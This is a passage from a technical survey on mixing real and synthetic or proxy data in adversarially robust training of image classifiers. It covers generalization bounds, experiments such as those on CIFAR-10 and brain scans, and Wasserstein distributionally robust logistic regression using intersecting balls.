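Mixing can help on real data only if it makes training choose a different classifier. Suppose that training picks the classifier $\bar h$ with the highest average robustness on $\bar D$ from some family, and that $h^*$ is the best in the family on $D$. The mixture can overrate $\bar h$ by at most $(1-p)\,\mathsf{cwd}$ and underrate $h^*$ by at most the same amount, so

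$$\mathsf{Rob}_d(\bar h,D)\ge\mathsf{Rob}_d(h^*,D)-2(1-p)\,\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D).$$

A larger $p$ therefore limits how much the wrong choice can reduce robustness. This assumes that training can optimize over the whole mixture, but in practice it uses only a finite sample.

### Which share counts as $p$

Sehwag and colleagues say that $p$ is usually very small because proxy samples far outnumber real ones, and that including the real data should therefore have little effect on the bound. This is true if $p$ is the share of real examples in the data set. For CIFAR-10 they had 50,000 real images and 10 million synthetic ones, so $p$ would be 0.5% and the bound would shrink by only that proportion.

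But they didn't train in those proportions. Half of each batch was real, and they minimized

$$0.4\;\mathbb{E}_{D}[L_{\mathrm{adv}}]+0.6\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde D}[L_{\mathrm{adv}}],$$

where $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked inputs. They estimated each expectation from samples and chose the weight of 0.4 by trying several values. This objective is the adversarial loss on a mixture with $p=0.4$, which shrinks the bound by 40%.

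The real-data share in the theorem should therefore be the real data's weight in the loss, because that determines which distribution training optimizes for. The make-up of the batches affects how noisy the updates are and how often each image appears. Sehwag and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. If each epoch was one pass through the real images, training used each real image 200 times and each synthetic image about once.

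The three shares are equal in the simplest procedure, which pools all the examples, draws random batches from the pool and weights every example equally. If each batch instead contains a fixed proportion of real images and the loss is a plain average over the batch, $p$ is that proportion.

### Sampling error

Raising the weight on real images costs nothing, but it doesn't add any new ones. Suppose we have $n$ real and $m$ proxy examples, all independent. The training objective is $p$ times the average loss on the real examples plus $1-p$ times the average loss on the proxy examples. For a fixed classifier whose loss has standard deviation $\sigma$ on both distributions, the standard deviation of this objective is

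$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{p^2}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{m}}.$$

Training compares many classifiers, so we replace $\sigma$ with a larger constant $C$ that covers the worst error among them. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in expected loss between $D$ and $\tilde D$ for any classifier in the family. The objective then differs from the expected loss on real data by at most about

$$E(p)=C\sqrt{\frac{p^2}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{m}}+(1-p)\Delta.$$

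The table shows this for $C=10$, $n=50{,}000$, $m=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\Delta=0.03$. The values of $C$ and $\Delta$ are illustrative, since nobody knows either one for a deep network.

| Real-data share $p$ | Sampling error | Shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data only) | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| 0.048 (all examples weighted equally) | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
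| 0 (proxy data only) | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.040 |

The minimum is near $p=0.23$, but the curve is so flat there that 0.25 gives the same total to three decimals.

The sampling error is lowest when every example has equal weight, which happens when $p$ equals the real share of the data, $n/(n+m)$. Raising $p$ slightly from there barely changes the sampling error but steadily reduces the shift term. So if $\Delta$ is positive, the best $p$ is always higher than the real share. This is a reason to weight real images above their share of the data, as Wang and colleagues did with $p=0.3$.

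Real data alone give the lowest bound when the shift $\Delta$ is at least $C/\sqrt n$, the error from using only the real sample, which is 0.045 here. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of proxy examples, so no amount of proxy data will lower the bound when the shift is that large. When the shift is smaller, even a modest proxy sample will lower the bound if given the right weight.

With unlimited proxy data, the bound becomes

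$$E(p)=p\,\frac{C}{\sqrt n}+(1-p)\Delta,$$

which is a straight line in $p$. Its lowest point is at $p=0$ or $p=1$, so the best choice is to use only proxy data or only real data. With the numbers above, the bound favours discarding all 50,000 real images.

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Real Data* that classical bounds show the same all-or-nothing behaviour when synthetic data is unlimited. They considered these bounds too loose because a moderate amount of synthetic data worked best in their experiments.

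One reason for the all-or-nothing answer is that the bound adds two worst cases. Suppose we only want to estimate the mean of some quantity. The average of $n$ real measurements has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and a proxy gives a value that is off by a fixed $\Delta$. If we combine them with weights $p$ and $1-p$, the expected squared error is

$$p^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-p)^2\Delta^2.$$

This is lowest at $p=\Delta^2/(\Delta^2+\sigma^2/n)$, which is strictly between 0 and 1. With $\sigma=10$ and the other numbers as above, the best $p$ is about 0.31. The typical error is then 0.025, compared with 0.030 for the proxy alone and 0.045 for the real data alone. Adding some real data helps here even when the proxy is better overall, because the random error is as likely to offset the proxy's error as to add to it.

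### Synthetic data as a regularizer

Shidani and colleagues looked for a bound that does favour a mixture. They started with kernel regression, which fits a function to noisy data while penalizing functions that are too complicated. The usual penalty pulls the fitted function towards zero. They instead pull it towards the function $g$ that produces the synthetic labels:

$$\min_f\;\frac{p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+(1-p)\,\|f-g\|^2.$$

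This corresponds roughly to having unlimited synthetic data with no noise in the labels. Let $\lambda=(1-p)/p$ be the ratio of synthetic to real weight. Their bound on the expected squared error is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\mathcal D+\sigma^2}{n\lambda^2}+\lambda^{2-\frac{1}{4r}}\,\mathcal D.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the real labels, $\mathcal D$ measures how far $g$ is from the true function, and $r$ describes the kernel, with larger values favouring smoother functions. The first term falls as we add synthetic weight and the second rises, so the bound is U-shaped. If we identify $\lambda$ with $m/n$, the best number of synthetic samples is of order

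$$m^*\asymp\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathcal D}\Big)^{\frac{4r}{16r+1}}\,n^{\frac{12r+1}{16r+1}}.$$

For $r=2$ the exponents are about 0.24 and 0.76, so doubling the real data raises the best number of synthetic samples by about 69%. The best ratio of synthetic to real data therefore falls as the real data set grows. A more accurate generator or noisier real labels raise the ratio.

The bound goes to infinity as $\lambda$ approaches zero, because the fit then has no penalty. An ordinary penalty ($g=0$) would also keep the bound finite, so some of the benefit of synthetic data in this bound comes from regularization in general.

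Their more general result covers other kinds of models, including neural networks that meet its assumptions. With $R^*$ for the lowest expected real loss in the family, and leaving out constant factors, it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_D(h)\big]\lesssim R^*+(1-p)\,\xi\,W_2(D,\tilde D)+p\,S(p).$$

$W_2$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance, and $\xi$ limits how fast the expected loss can change as the distribution changes. $S(p)$ comes from algorithmic stability, the idea that a model generalizes well if replacing one training example hardly changes its losses. $S(p)$ shrinks with more real examples or more weight on the synthetic data. Adding real examples can shrink it very slowly, at best at the rate $n^{-2/(d^*+2)}$, where $d^*$ is roughly the number of dimensions in which the real data vary. If $d^*$ is 20, a thousand times as much real data only about halves $S(p)$.

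The minimum of this bound lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if $\xi W_2$ is larger than $S(0)$, though Shidani and colleagues describe this bound as U-shaped too. With a closer proxy, the bound is lowest with no real data. It is never lowest with real data alone, because $S(p)$ goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1. The theorem also requires the proxy to be within some unspecified distance of the real distribution, so we can't tell from it when a proxy is too poor to use.

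They tested the predicted U-shape on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. They trained a network to outline lesions using 100 scans, or about 4,500 image slices, and validated it on 20 more scans from the same organization. A diffusion model trained on the organization's remaining scans generated the synthetic data.

Adding real scans steadily lowered the validation loss, while adding synthetic scans lowered it at first and then raised it. The loss was lowest at about two synthetic images per real one, or $p\approx1/3$. To make the proxy worse, the researchers took images from the diffusion model before it had finished removing the noise. The U-shaped loss curve became sharper as the images got noisier.

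These results support the U-shape, but the generator was trained on many scans that the lesion network was not, so some of the gain may come from those extra scans. The formula for the best ratio also can't be used to choose a mixture, because its result depends on the scale of the pixel values. It gave 1.96 on the original scale, close to the observed 2, but 0.12 after the usual normalization. Shidani and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation.

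They also considered training scans that came from a different organization than the test scans. In that case both training sets are proxies, say $\tilde D_1$ and $\tilde D_2$, with weights $p$ and $1-p$. The shift term becomes a weighted sum of the two distances to $D$. The same holds for average robustness, by linearity and the main theorem of Sehwag and colleagues:

$$\big|\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,p\tilde D_1+(1-p)\tilde D_2)-\mathsf{Rob}_d(h,D)\big|\le p\,\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D_1)+(1-p)\,\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D_2).$$

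In the experiment, synthetic scans that resembled the test scans improved the results considerably. When the synthetic scans were very noisy, adding more scans from the other organization worked better. Based on a single medical task, Shidani and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of one to two synthetic images per original under such a shift.

### Generators trained on the same real data

The sampling calculation above treated the two samples as independent, but researchers often train the generator on the same real images that they then mix with its output. An unusual real image can therefore influence the classifier both directly and through the synthetic images. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (Zheng, Wu and Li, 2023) derives a bound that accounts for this dependence.

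The proof uses two measures of sensitivity. The first, $\beta$, is the most that the loss on any example can change when we replace one of the classifier's training examples. The second, $\mathcal T$, is the most that the distribution of the whole synthetic sample can change, in total variation distance, when we replace one of the generator's training examples. The proof combines these as $2\beta+2M\mathcal T$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss.

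Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, extended this to a bound on excess risk, the amount by which a classifier's expected loss on real data exceeds the lowest in its family. All examples have equal weight, so $p=n/(n+m)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk is at most a constant times

$$2(1-p)M\,\mathrm{TV}(D,\tilde D)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n+m}}+p\,M\,\mathcal T\log n\,\log\frac1\delta,$$

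plus the training loss and two terms involving $\beta$. The factor of 2 has the same origin as in the average-robustness bound above. The mixture can make the chosen classifier look too good and the best one look too bad.

More synthetic data increase the first term and decrease the second. The third term can be large if the generator used the classifier's real data, and would be zero otherwise. With 50,000 real images, a million synthetic ones, $M=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\mathcal T=1$, the third term is about 1.5, more than the highest possible error rate. $\mathcal T$ also tends to grow with the number of synthetic images, because a large sample reveals even a slight change in the generator. Kua and Song did not estimate $\mathcal T$ or $\beta$ for their networks.

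The bound also can't explain their largest gains. With 45,000 real CIFAR-10 training images, a hidden constant of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is only 0.008 without any synthetic data, so adding some can lower it by at most 0.008. They estimated that the total variation distance was at least 0.03 even for their best generator, because one classifier's error rates on real and synthetic images differed by that much. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, the first term is therefore at least 0.03. Leaving aside the $\beta$ terms and the training loss, adding synthetic data makes the bound worse for every generator they tried, yet it made several of their classifiers much more accurate.

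A simpler result in the same paper is more useful. A classifier trained on the mixture can't do better than the best classifier in its family, so the gain from adding synthetic data is at most the excess risk of the classifier trained on real data alone, which is small if that classifier is already close to the best.

### Accuracy with and without synthetic data

Kua and Song trained four kinds of image classifier on six data sets, with up to eight synthetic images per real one. Each of their four generators learned only from the classifier's own training images, so the synthetic images added no outside information. They did not test any of the classifiers against attacks.

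Classifiers that started less accurate usually gained the most on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, went from 85.4% to 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with eight synthetic images per real one. ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network, went from 41.9% to 66.4% on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in a hundred classes. ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, started at 76.7% on CIFAR-100 and stayed within two points of that with the three better generators, usually slightly below.

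The remaining generator, a variational autoencoder, produced blurry images that the classifiers handled very differently from real ones. On CIFAR-10, the estimated lower bound on its total variation distance was 0.77, and the generator helped much less than the others. Generators with larger estimated distances tended to help less on five of the six data sets. The distances and the gains were calculated from the same test errors, so part of this relationship may be an artefact.

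Kua and Song also kept only part of the real data and retrained the generator on that part. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy in percent when the number of added images equals the number of real ones. The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, and the transformed images are copies of real ones altered by, for example, cropping or flipping.

| Real images | CIFAR-10: real only | With synthetic | With transformed | CIFAR-100: real only | With synthetic | With transformed |
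|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 84.2 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| 18,000 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| 27,000 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| 36,000 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 75.1 |
| 45,000 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 76.9 |

Synthetic images helped when real images were scarce and hurt slightly when real images were plentiful, as expected from the trade-off between sampling error and shift. This held even though the generators also got worse with less data. On CIFAR-100, the estimated lower bound on this generator's distance from the real data rose from 0.08 with all the real images to 0.31 with a fifth of them.

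But the transformed copies, which need no generator, did better than the synthetic images in every row. They also gave most of the largest gains with the other classifiers. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the training set, which partly explains these results. Adding eight images per real one meant nine times as many weight updates, whatever the source of the images. Many of the gains may therefore come from longer training on varied images rather than from anything the generator learned.

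The distances used so far depend only on the two distributions. Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, instead compare the classifier's outputs on real and synthetic examples in the same region of input space. Two distributions can then differ greatly in pixel values and still count as close, provided the classifier gives similar outputs on both and has a low loss on the synthetic data. The paper's bound also includes a term for how much the outputs vary within each region. Nguyen and colleagues call this local robustness, but it is an average over nearby data, so it does not protect against a worst-case attack.

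Their bound also has a sampling term proportional to $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m$, which is large when there are few real images. With 16 real images, ten regions, unlimited synthetic data and a loss of at most 1, this term is about 1.15 at 95% confidence. That exceeds the maximum loss, so the bound is vacuous. Nguyen and colleagues still used the bound to design a training method, which beat earlier methods on several few-shot image classification tasks.

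### Extending the bounds to attacked inputs

These bounds on accuracy and expected loss are for unperturbed inputs. To use them for adversarial training, we replace the ordinary loss with the worst loss within the budget:

$$\ell_\varepsilon(h,x,y)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(h,x+\delta,y).$$

The comparison by total variation carries over unchanged. Kua and Song prove it for any loss between 0 and $M$ by writing the expected loss as

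$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=\int_0^M\Pr(\ell>t)\,dt.$$

For each $t$, the probability of the event that the loss exceeds $t$ differs between $D$ and $\tilde D$ by at most the total variation distance. Integrating over $t$ bounds the difference in expected loss by $M\,\mathrm{TV}(D,\tilde D)$. The argument doesn't depend on how the loss varies with the input, so it also holds for $\ell_\varepsilon$.

If we count each successful attack as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, then for the mixture this gives

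$$\big|\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(h,\bar D)-\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(h,D)\big|\le(1-p)\,\mathrm{TV}(D,\tilde D).$$

Both sides of the bound use the same budget, whereas the guarantee based on cwd needed an extra budget $t$ on the proxy. However, total variation ignores how close the points are, so it may be too large to be informative for images.

A Wasserstein comparison requires a limit on how fast the loss can change with the input, so suppose that moving an input by a distance $s$ changes $L$ by at most $Ks$. The same limit then holds for $\ell_\varepsilon$, because applying one input's worst perturbation to another input at distance $s$ lowers the loss by at most $Ks$, and the second input's own worst perturbation gives a loss at least as high. With equal class frequencies, the expected loss under attack therefore differs between $D$ and $\tilde D$ by at most $K\,\mathsf{cwd}_d(D,\tilde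 D)$, and between $D$ and the mixture by at most $1-p$ times this bound.

The attack doesn't increase $K$, but $K$ is already extremely large for ordinary deep networks. The 0-1 loss has no finite $K$ because the loss jumps at the decision boundary. The bound on average robustness avoids this problem because it doesn't require the network to be smooth.

The full theorem of Shidani and colleagues doesn't carry over as directly to the loss under attack. It assumes that the loss depends only on the network's output at the given input and varies smoothly with that output. The loss under attack depends on the outputs at all the inputs within the budget, and it can have a kink where the best attack switches from one perturbation to another, so the stability part of their proof would have to be redone.

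In Kua and Song's bound, $\mathcal T$ depends only on the generator, so an attack doesn't change it. But $\beta$ would have to limit how much the loss under attack changes with the training sample, and robust overfitting suggests that this loss is much more sensitive to the sample than the ordinary loss is.

The limit on the gain also applies to adversarial training, where it leaves much more room for improvement. After training on real data alone, ResNet-18 misclassified only about 5% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images, so adding synthetic images could not have raised its accuracy by more than about 5 points. Huang and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 55.3% for plain adversarial training, which leaves room for a gain of up to about 45 points.

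## Combining the two data sets by worst-case optimization

Pooling the samples means choosing a real-data share $p$ and fitting the classifier to that mixture. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) instead uses each sample to limit where the real distribution can lie. It then trains the classifier to minimize loss under attack on the worst distribution within both limits. The paper develops the method for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, where most of the steps have simple formulas.

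### The worst distribution near a sample

Distributionally robust optimization picks the decision that does best under the worst distribution in some set. The set is often a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a transport distance $\rho$ of the training sample. Let $P$ be the distribution that gives each of the $N$ real training examples equal weight, and $\beta$ the classifier's weights. The problem is then

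$$\min_\beta\;\max_{Q:\,W(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell_\beta(x,y)\big].$$

If the ball contains $D$, the classifier's expected loss on real data is at most the worst-case loss that training minimized. This protects against overfitting, because a classifier that does well only on the exact training examples has a high worst-case loss. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) showed how to minimize the worst-case loss efficiently for logistic regression when there are no attacks.

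Here $W$ is the type-1 Wasserstein distance. Like the cwd, it is the average distance that examples move, but an example may also change its label, which adds a fixed amount $\kappa$ to its distance. The type-$\infty$ distance $W_\infty$ is instead the longest distance that any example has to move, and in what follows it does not allow label changes.

Ordinary adversarial training is already worst-case optimization over a type-$\infty$ ball:

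$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_\beta(x+\delta,y)\Big]=\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_\beta(x,y)\big].$$

Changing the distribution so that no example moves further than $\varepsilon$ amounts to choosing a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ for each example. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves this for general losses, and *Better Safe Than Sorry* uses it to derive its bound for poisoned data.

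An adversarially trained classifier therefore has some protection against a change of distribution, provided that nobody attacks it. An attacker can use the whole budget, leaving none for the difference between the sample and $D$. Training with a larger budget is a poor remedy, because the type-$\infty$ distance can be large even when the sampling error is small. Suppose half of all real inputs are at 0 and half at 10, but the sample has 48% at 0 and 52% at 10. Correcting the sample means moving 2% of it by 10. The type-1 distance is only 0.2, but the type-$\infty$ distance is 10, and a budget of 10 would let the attacker turn either kind of input into the other. Selvi and colleagues therefore keep the budget $\varepsilon$ for the attacker and add a type-1 ball to deal with sampling error.

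### One ball around the real sample

For labels $y=\pm1$, the logistic loss is

$$\ell_\beta(x,y)=\log\big(1+e^{-y\,\beta\cdot x}\big).$$

It falls as $y\,\beta\cdot x$ rises, so the best attack lowers this product as far as the budget allows. The largest possible reduction is $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. For an $\ell_2$ attack this is the Euclidean length of $\beta$, and for an $\ell_\infty$ attack it is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss under the worst attack is therefore

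$$\ell^{\,\varepsilon}_\beta(x,y)=\log\big(1+e^{-y\,\beta\cdot x+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*}\big).$$

This replaces the approximate inner maximization by PGD with an exact formula. The new loss is still convex in $\beta$, and moving an input by a distance $s$ changes it by at most $s\|\beta\|_*$. Moving the data by $\rho$ on average can then raise the expected loss by at most $\rho\|\beta\|_*$. If label changes are too expensive to matter and the ball uses the same norm as the attack, the one-ball problem becomes

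$$\min_\beta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell^{\,\varepsilon}_\beta(x_i,y_i)+\rho\,\|\beta\|_*.$$

The ball acts as a penalty on large weights. The attack also penalizes large weights, but mostly through examples near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it. The ball's penalty is the same however well the classifier fits the sample. When the distance assigned to a label change is small enough to matter, the problem gains some constraints but stays convex, and standard solvers can handle it.

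### A second ball around the proxy sample

Let $\tilde P$ give equal weight to each of $M$ proxy examples. The full method considers only distributions that are within $\rho$ of the real sample and within $\tilde\rho$ of the proxy sample:

$$\min_\beta\;\max_{\substack{W(Q,P)\le\rho\\ W(Q,\tilde P)\le\tilde\rho}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell^{\,\varepsilon}_\beta(x,y)\big].$$

The guarantee requires only that $D$ be in the set. Removing other distributions can't raise the worst-case loss, and training no longer has to account for them. For example, suppose the real sample shows that the mean of some feature is within 3 of 0, and the proxy sample shows that it is within 2 of 4. With the real sample alone, training has to account for any mean from $-3$ to 3, but using both samples narrows the range to between 2 and 3.

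*Distributionally Robust Data Join* (2022) had already intersected two balls for logistic regression, though without attacks and for data sets that share only some of their columns. The worst case is hard to compute because it requires finding the input with the highest loss after subtracting one penalty for its distance from a real example and another for its distance from a proxy example. With only the first penalty, the worst input is the real example itself unless the loss outgrows the penalty without limit, but with both penalties it can be somewhere else.

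Selvi and colleagues state that the exact problem is NP-hard even with one real and one proxy example. Their proof rewrites the problem as a special case of a two-stage problem that is NP-hard in general, but a special case of a hard problem can be easy. For given weights, the loss depends on the input only through the number $\beta\cdot x$, so one could search over that number for the worst input. The exact problem may therefore be easier than they state.

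In any case, they solve a convex approximation. The idea is to split the weights into two parts, $\beta=u+v$, and to measure one part from a real example $x_i$ and the other from a proxy example $\tilde x_j$:

$$\beta\cdot x=u\cdot x_i+v\cdot\tilde x_j+u\cdot(x-x_i)+v\cdot(x-\tilde x_j).$$

If all three have the label $y$, the loss at $x$ is then at most

$$\log\big(1+e^{-y(u\cdot x_i+v\cdot\tilde x_j)+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*}\big)+\|u\|_*\|x-x_i\|+\|v\|_*\|x-\tilde x_j\|.$$

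Averaged over the data, the last two terms are at most $\rho\|u\|_*+\tilde\rho\|v\|_*$. If the proxy ball is small, it helps to shift some of the weight from $u$ to $v$, where the penalty is lower, although the classifier then has to fit that part to proxy examples. The actual method chooses a separate split for every pair of examples and also allows label changes. It gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the guarantee still holds despite the approximation.

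Setting $v=0$ for every pair recovers the one-ball problem, which does not involve the proxy. Training therefore uses the proxy only if doing so lowers the bound. This safeguard works only if $\tilde\rho$ is large enough, because a proxy ball that is too small can exclude $D$ and make the bound too low.

The approximation needs one constraint per label for every pair of a real and a proxy example. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a million synthetic ones, that would be 100 billion constraints. Selvi and colleagues report solving problems with 1,000 features and 10,000 examples of each kind in 134 to 232 seconds. But a problem of that size would have about 200 billion variables, far more than their machines' 16 GB of memory could hold, so the reported sizes are probably a misprint. Selvi and colleagues suggest that faster algorithms could make the method usable on the last layer of a pretrained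 neural network.

### Where the pooled mixture lies

Pooled adversarial training minimizes the loss under attack on $pP+(1-p)\tilde P$. As in the mixture theorem, turning the real sample into this mixture costs $(1-p)\,W(P,\tilde P)$. Turning the proxy sample into it costs $p\,W(P,\tilde P)$. The mixture therefore lies in both balls exactly when

$$\rho\ge(1-p)\,W(P,\tilde P)\quad\text{and}\quad\tilde\rho\ge p\,W(P,\tilde P).$$

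Selvi and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition, that the radii sum to at least $W(P,\tilde P)$ and satisfy $\tilde\rho/\rho=p/(1-p)$. If every example has equal weight, this ratio is $N/M$, so the larger sample gets the smaller ball.

When the condition holds, the mixture is one of the distributions the classifier must handle, but it need not be the worst one. In the earlier example, with real points at $\pm2$, proxy points at $\pm2.5$ and $p=0.4$, the mixture is in the intersection if $\rho=0.3$ and $\tilde\rho=0.2$. The distribution with all its points at $\pm2.3$ is also in the intersection, but pooling could never produce it. The two methods can therefore give different classifiers from the same data.

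### How large the balls must be

The method needs radii that are large enough for both balls to contain $D$. If extreme inputs are rare enough and there are $n>2$ features, suitable radii are, leaving constants aside,

$$\rho\approx N^{-1/n},\qquad \tilde\rho\approx W(D,\tilde D)+M^{-1/n}.$$

With 10 features and 1,000 real examples, $N^{-1/n}$ is about 0.50, and halving it would take 1,024 times as many examples. With 50,000 images of 3,072 features, it is above 0.99, compared with 1 for a single image. The real ball therefore hardly shrinks for data like CIFAR-10.

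This can be avoided with a single ball. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that the loss guarantee can hold even if the ball doesn't contain $D$, and that the smallest radius that preserves it often shrinks much faster than $N^{-1/n}$. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved a guarantee for a broad class of losses that avoids the dependence on dimension. Selvi and colleagues' guarantee for two balls, however, requires both to contain $D$. If each ball misses $D$ with probability 2.5%, the intersection can miss it with probability up to 5%. Keeping the same confidence as with one ball therefore requires a larger real ball, by about 2% for 10 features, again ignoring constants.

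Adding proxy data shrinks only the second term of $\tilde\rho$. The first term, the distance between the two distributions, stays the same, so the worst-case loss may not approach the true loss however many proxy examples there are. With unlimited real data, the real ball shrinks towards $D$ even without the proxy, so Selvi and colleagues consider the method unhelpful in that case. The method is meant for small real samples and a proxy at a known, modest distance from the real distribution.

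But $W(D,\tilde D)$ is usually unknown. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) showed that estimating it from the samples alone can make the proxy data useless. The natural safe choice for the radius of the proxy ball is $\tilde\rho=W(P,\tilde P)+\rho$. By the triangle inequality, the proxy ball then contains every distribution within $\rho$ of the real sample, so the intersection of the two balls is the same as if there were no proxy data.

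The proxy therefore helps only if there is other evidence that it is close to $D$. Rychener and colleagues express this knowledge as a prior probability distribution over the distance, and show that a more confident prior permits smaller balls. Selvi and colleagues mention cases where the distance is known, such as some synthetic data released to protect privacy, but in their experiments they chose the radii by cross-validation. They repeatedly trained on four fifths of the real training data and kept the radii that worked best on the remaining fifth. This is a sensible way to tune the method, but the theorem's confidence level doesn't apply to radii chosen this way, so the experiments show how well the method works in practice without testing its guarantee.

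### Results for logistic regression

The first experiments used ten small data sets from the standard UCI repository. Selvi and colleagues set aside 40% of each data set for testing, trained on 15%, and fitted a simple generator, a Gaussian copula, to the other 45%. They repeated this ten times. The training sets had between 24 and 690 examples, with 9 to 102 features.

In the second set of experiments, the task was to tell the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart. Each of the 25 runs used 1,000 real training images from MNIST and 1,000 proxy images from EMNIST, a larger collection that includes digits written by a different group, high school students. Selvi and colleagues first removed the MNIST images that EMNIST also contains.

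The table shows test error in percent. The UCI row is the average over the ten data sets. The worst attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula, so these errors don't depend on how good an approximate attack is. All the methods designed to resist attacks were given the norm and budget in advance.

| Data and attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Pooled with proxy | One ball | Two balls |
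|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI, $\ell_2$, 0.05 | 23.2 | 21.7 | 19.3 | 17.8 | 16.3 |
| MNIST, no attack | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| MNIST, $\ell_1$, 68/255 | 2.17 | 1.84 | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 99.93 | 3.36 | 2.54 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 100.00 | 2.60 | 2.38 | 2.20 | 1.95 |

Using two balls gave the lowest error in every row, and on each of the ten UCI data sets at this budget. But most of the improvement over adversarial training came from the first ball, which uses no proxy data. On UCI, the first ball lowered the average error by 3.9 points and the second by another 1.5. The first ball alone gave lower error than pooled training on all ten data sets, although pooled training used the proxy data.

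This isn't quite a fair test of pooling, because the pooled classifier had no ball to protect it against overfitting. A single ball around the pooled sample would have been a closer comparison, but Selvi and colleagues didn't try it. They did test adversarial training with a larger budget on MNIST. Its error was higher than that of one type-1 ball under every attack, for example 1.40% against 0.66% for the $\ell_1$ attack, as one would expect if the type-$\infty$ distance handles sampling error badly.

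The second ball helped most on the data sets with the fewest real examples. On "spect", with 24 training examples, it reduced the error from 25.5% to 21.6%. On "spambase", with 690 examples, it reduced the error from 9.83% to 9.81%. However, the UCI generator was trained on three times as many real examples as the classifier, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

When Selvi and colleagues swapped the proportions, training on 45% of the data and fitting the generator to 15%, two balls still did best. Pooling became more competitive, and on the "ecoli" data set it overtook the single ball. The errors there were 8.89% for two balls, 9.04% for pooling and 9.41% for the single ball.

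Cross-validation often selected a proxy ball so large that the proxy data had no effect. On the "annealing" data set, it selected a very large ball in 7 of the 10 runs with the attack, and without an attack the one-ball and two-ball errors were identical. It also consistently selected large balls when the researchers deliberately spoiled the generator by making each feature uniformly distributed.

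Stronger attacks made the proxy more useful in an experiment on artificial data with 100 real and 200 proxy examples. With no attack, cross-validation for pooled training gave each proxy example an average of 0.002 times the weight of a real one. At the largest attack budget this rose to 0.29 times, which lowered the real data's share of the total weight from about 0.996 to 0.63. The proxy ball also shrank relative to the real one. These results fit the finding of Schmidt and colleagues that robust training can need more data than ordinary training, because when more data is needed, a larger sample can make up for more error in the proxy.

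### Several sources of data

Rychener and colleagues study the same kind of intersection for any number of data sources, but without attacks and mainly for business decisions. If the distances are known, even distant sources can help. For example, if two sources are 10 apart and $D$ is within 5.1 of each, far fewer distributions satisfy both conditions than either one alone.

The exact method requires the loss to be the maximum of several concave functions, which rules out the logistic loss. For losses that meet this requirement, the computation is manageable if either the number of sources or the number of features stays fixed. If both can grow, even deciding whether the balls share a distribution is NP-hard.

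They also compare the intersection with two ways of averaging the sources. Pooling bell curves that have the same width but different centres gives a wider distribution, often with several peaks. A Wasserstein barycentre of these curves keeps their shape and width, with a centre between theirs. It is the distribution with the smallest weighted total of (usually squared) transport distances to the sources. But barycentres can be unstable. In a stock-ordering example, a tiny change in the data made the best order for one product jump from nothing to about half the maximum. The solution from intersecting balls changes continuously under mild conditions.

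*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2022) argues that intersecting balls can be too cautious when the sources differ widely, because a single radius shared by all of them must then be large. Giving each source its own radius, as Rychener and colleagues and Selvi and colleagues do, avoids much of this problem. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) describes a third option, preparing for every possible mixture of the sources. With one real and one proxy sample, this means minimizing the larger of the two expected losses, because the loss on a mixture always lies between them.

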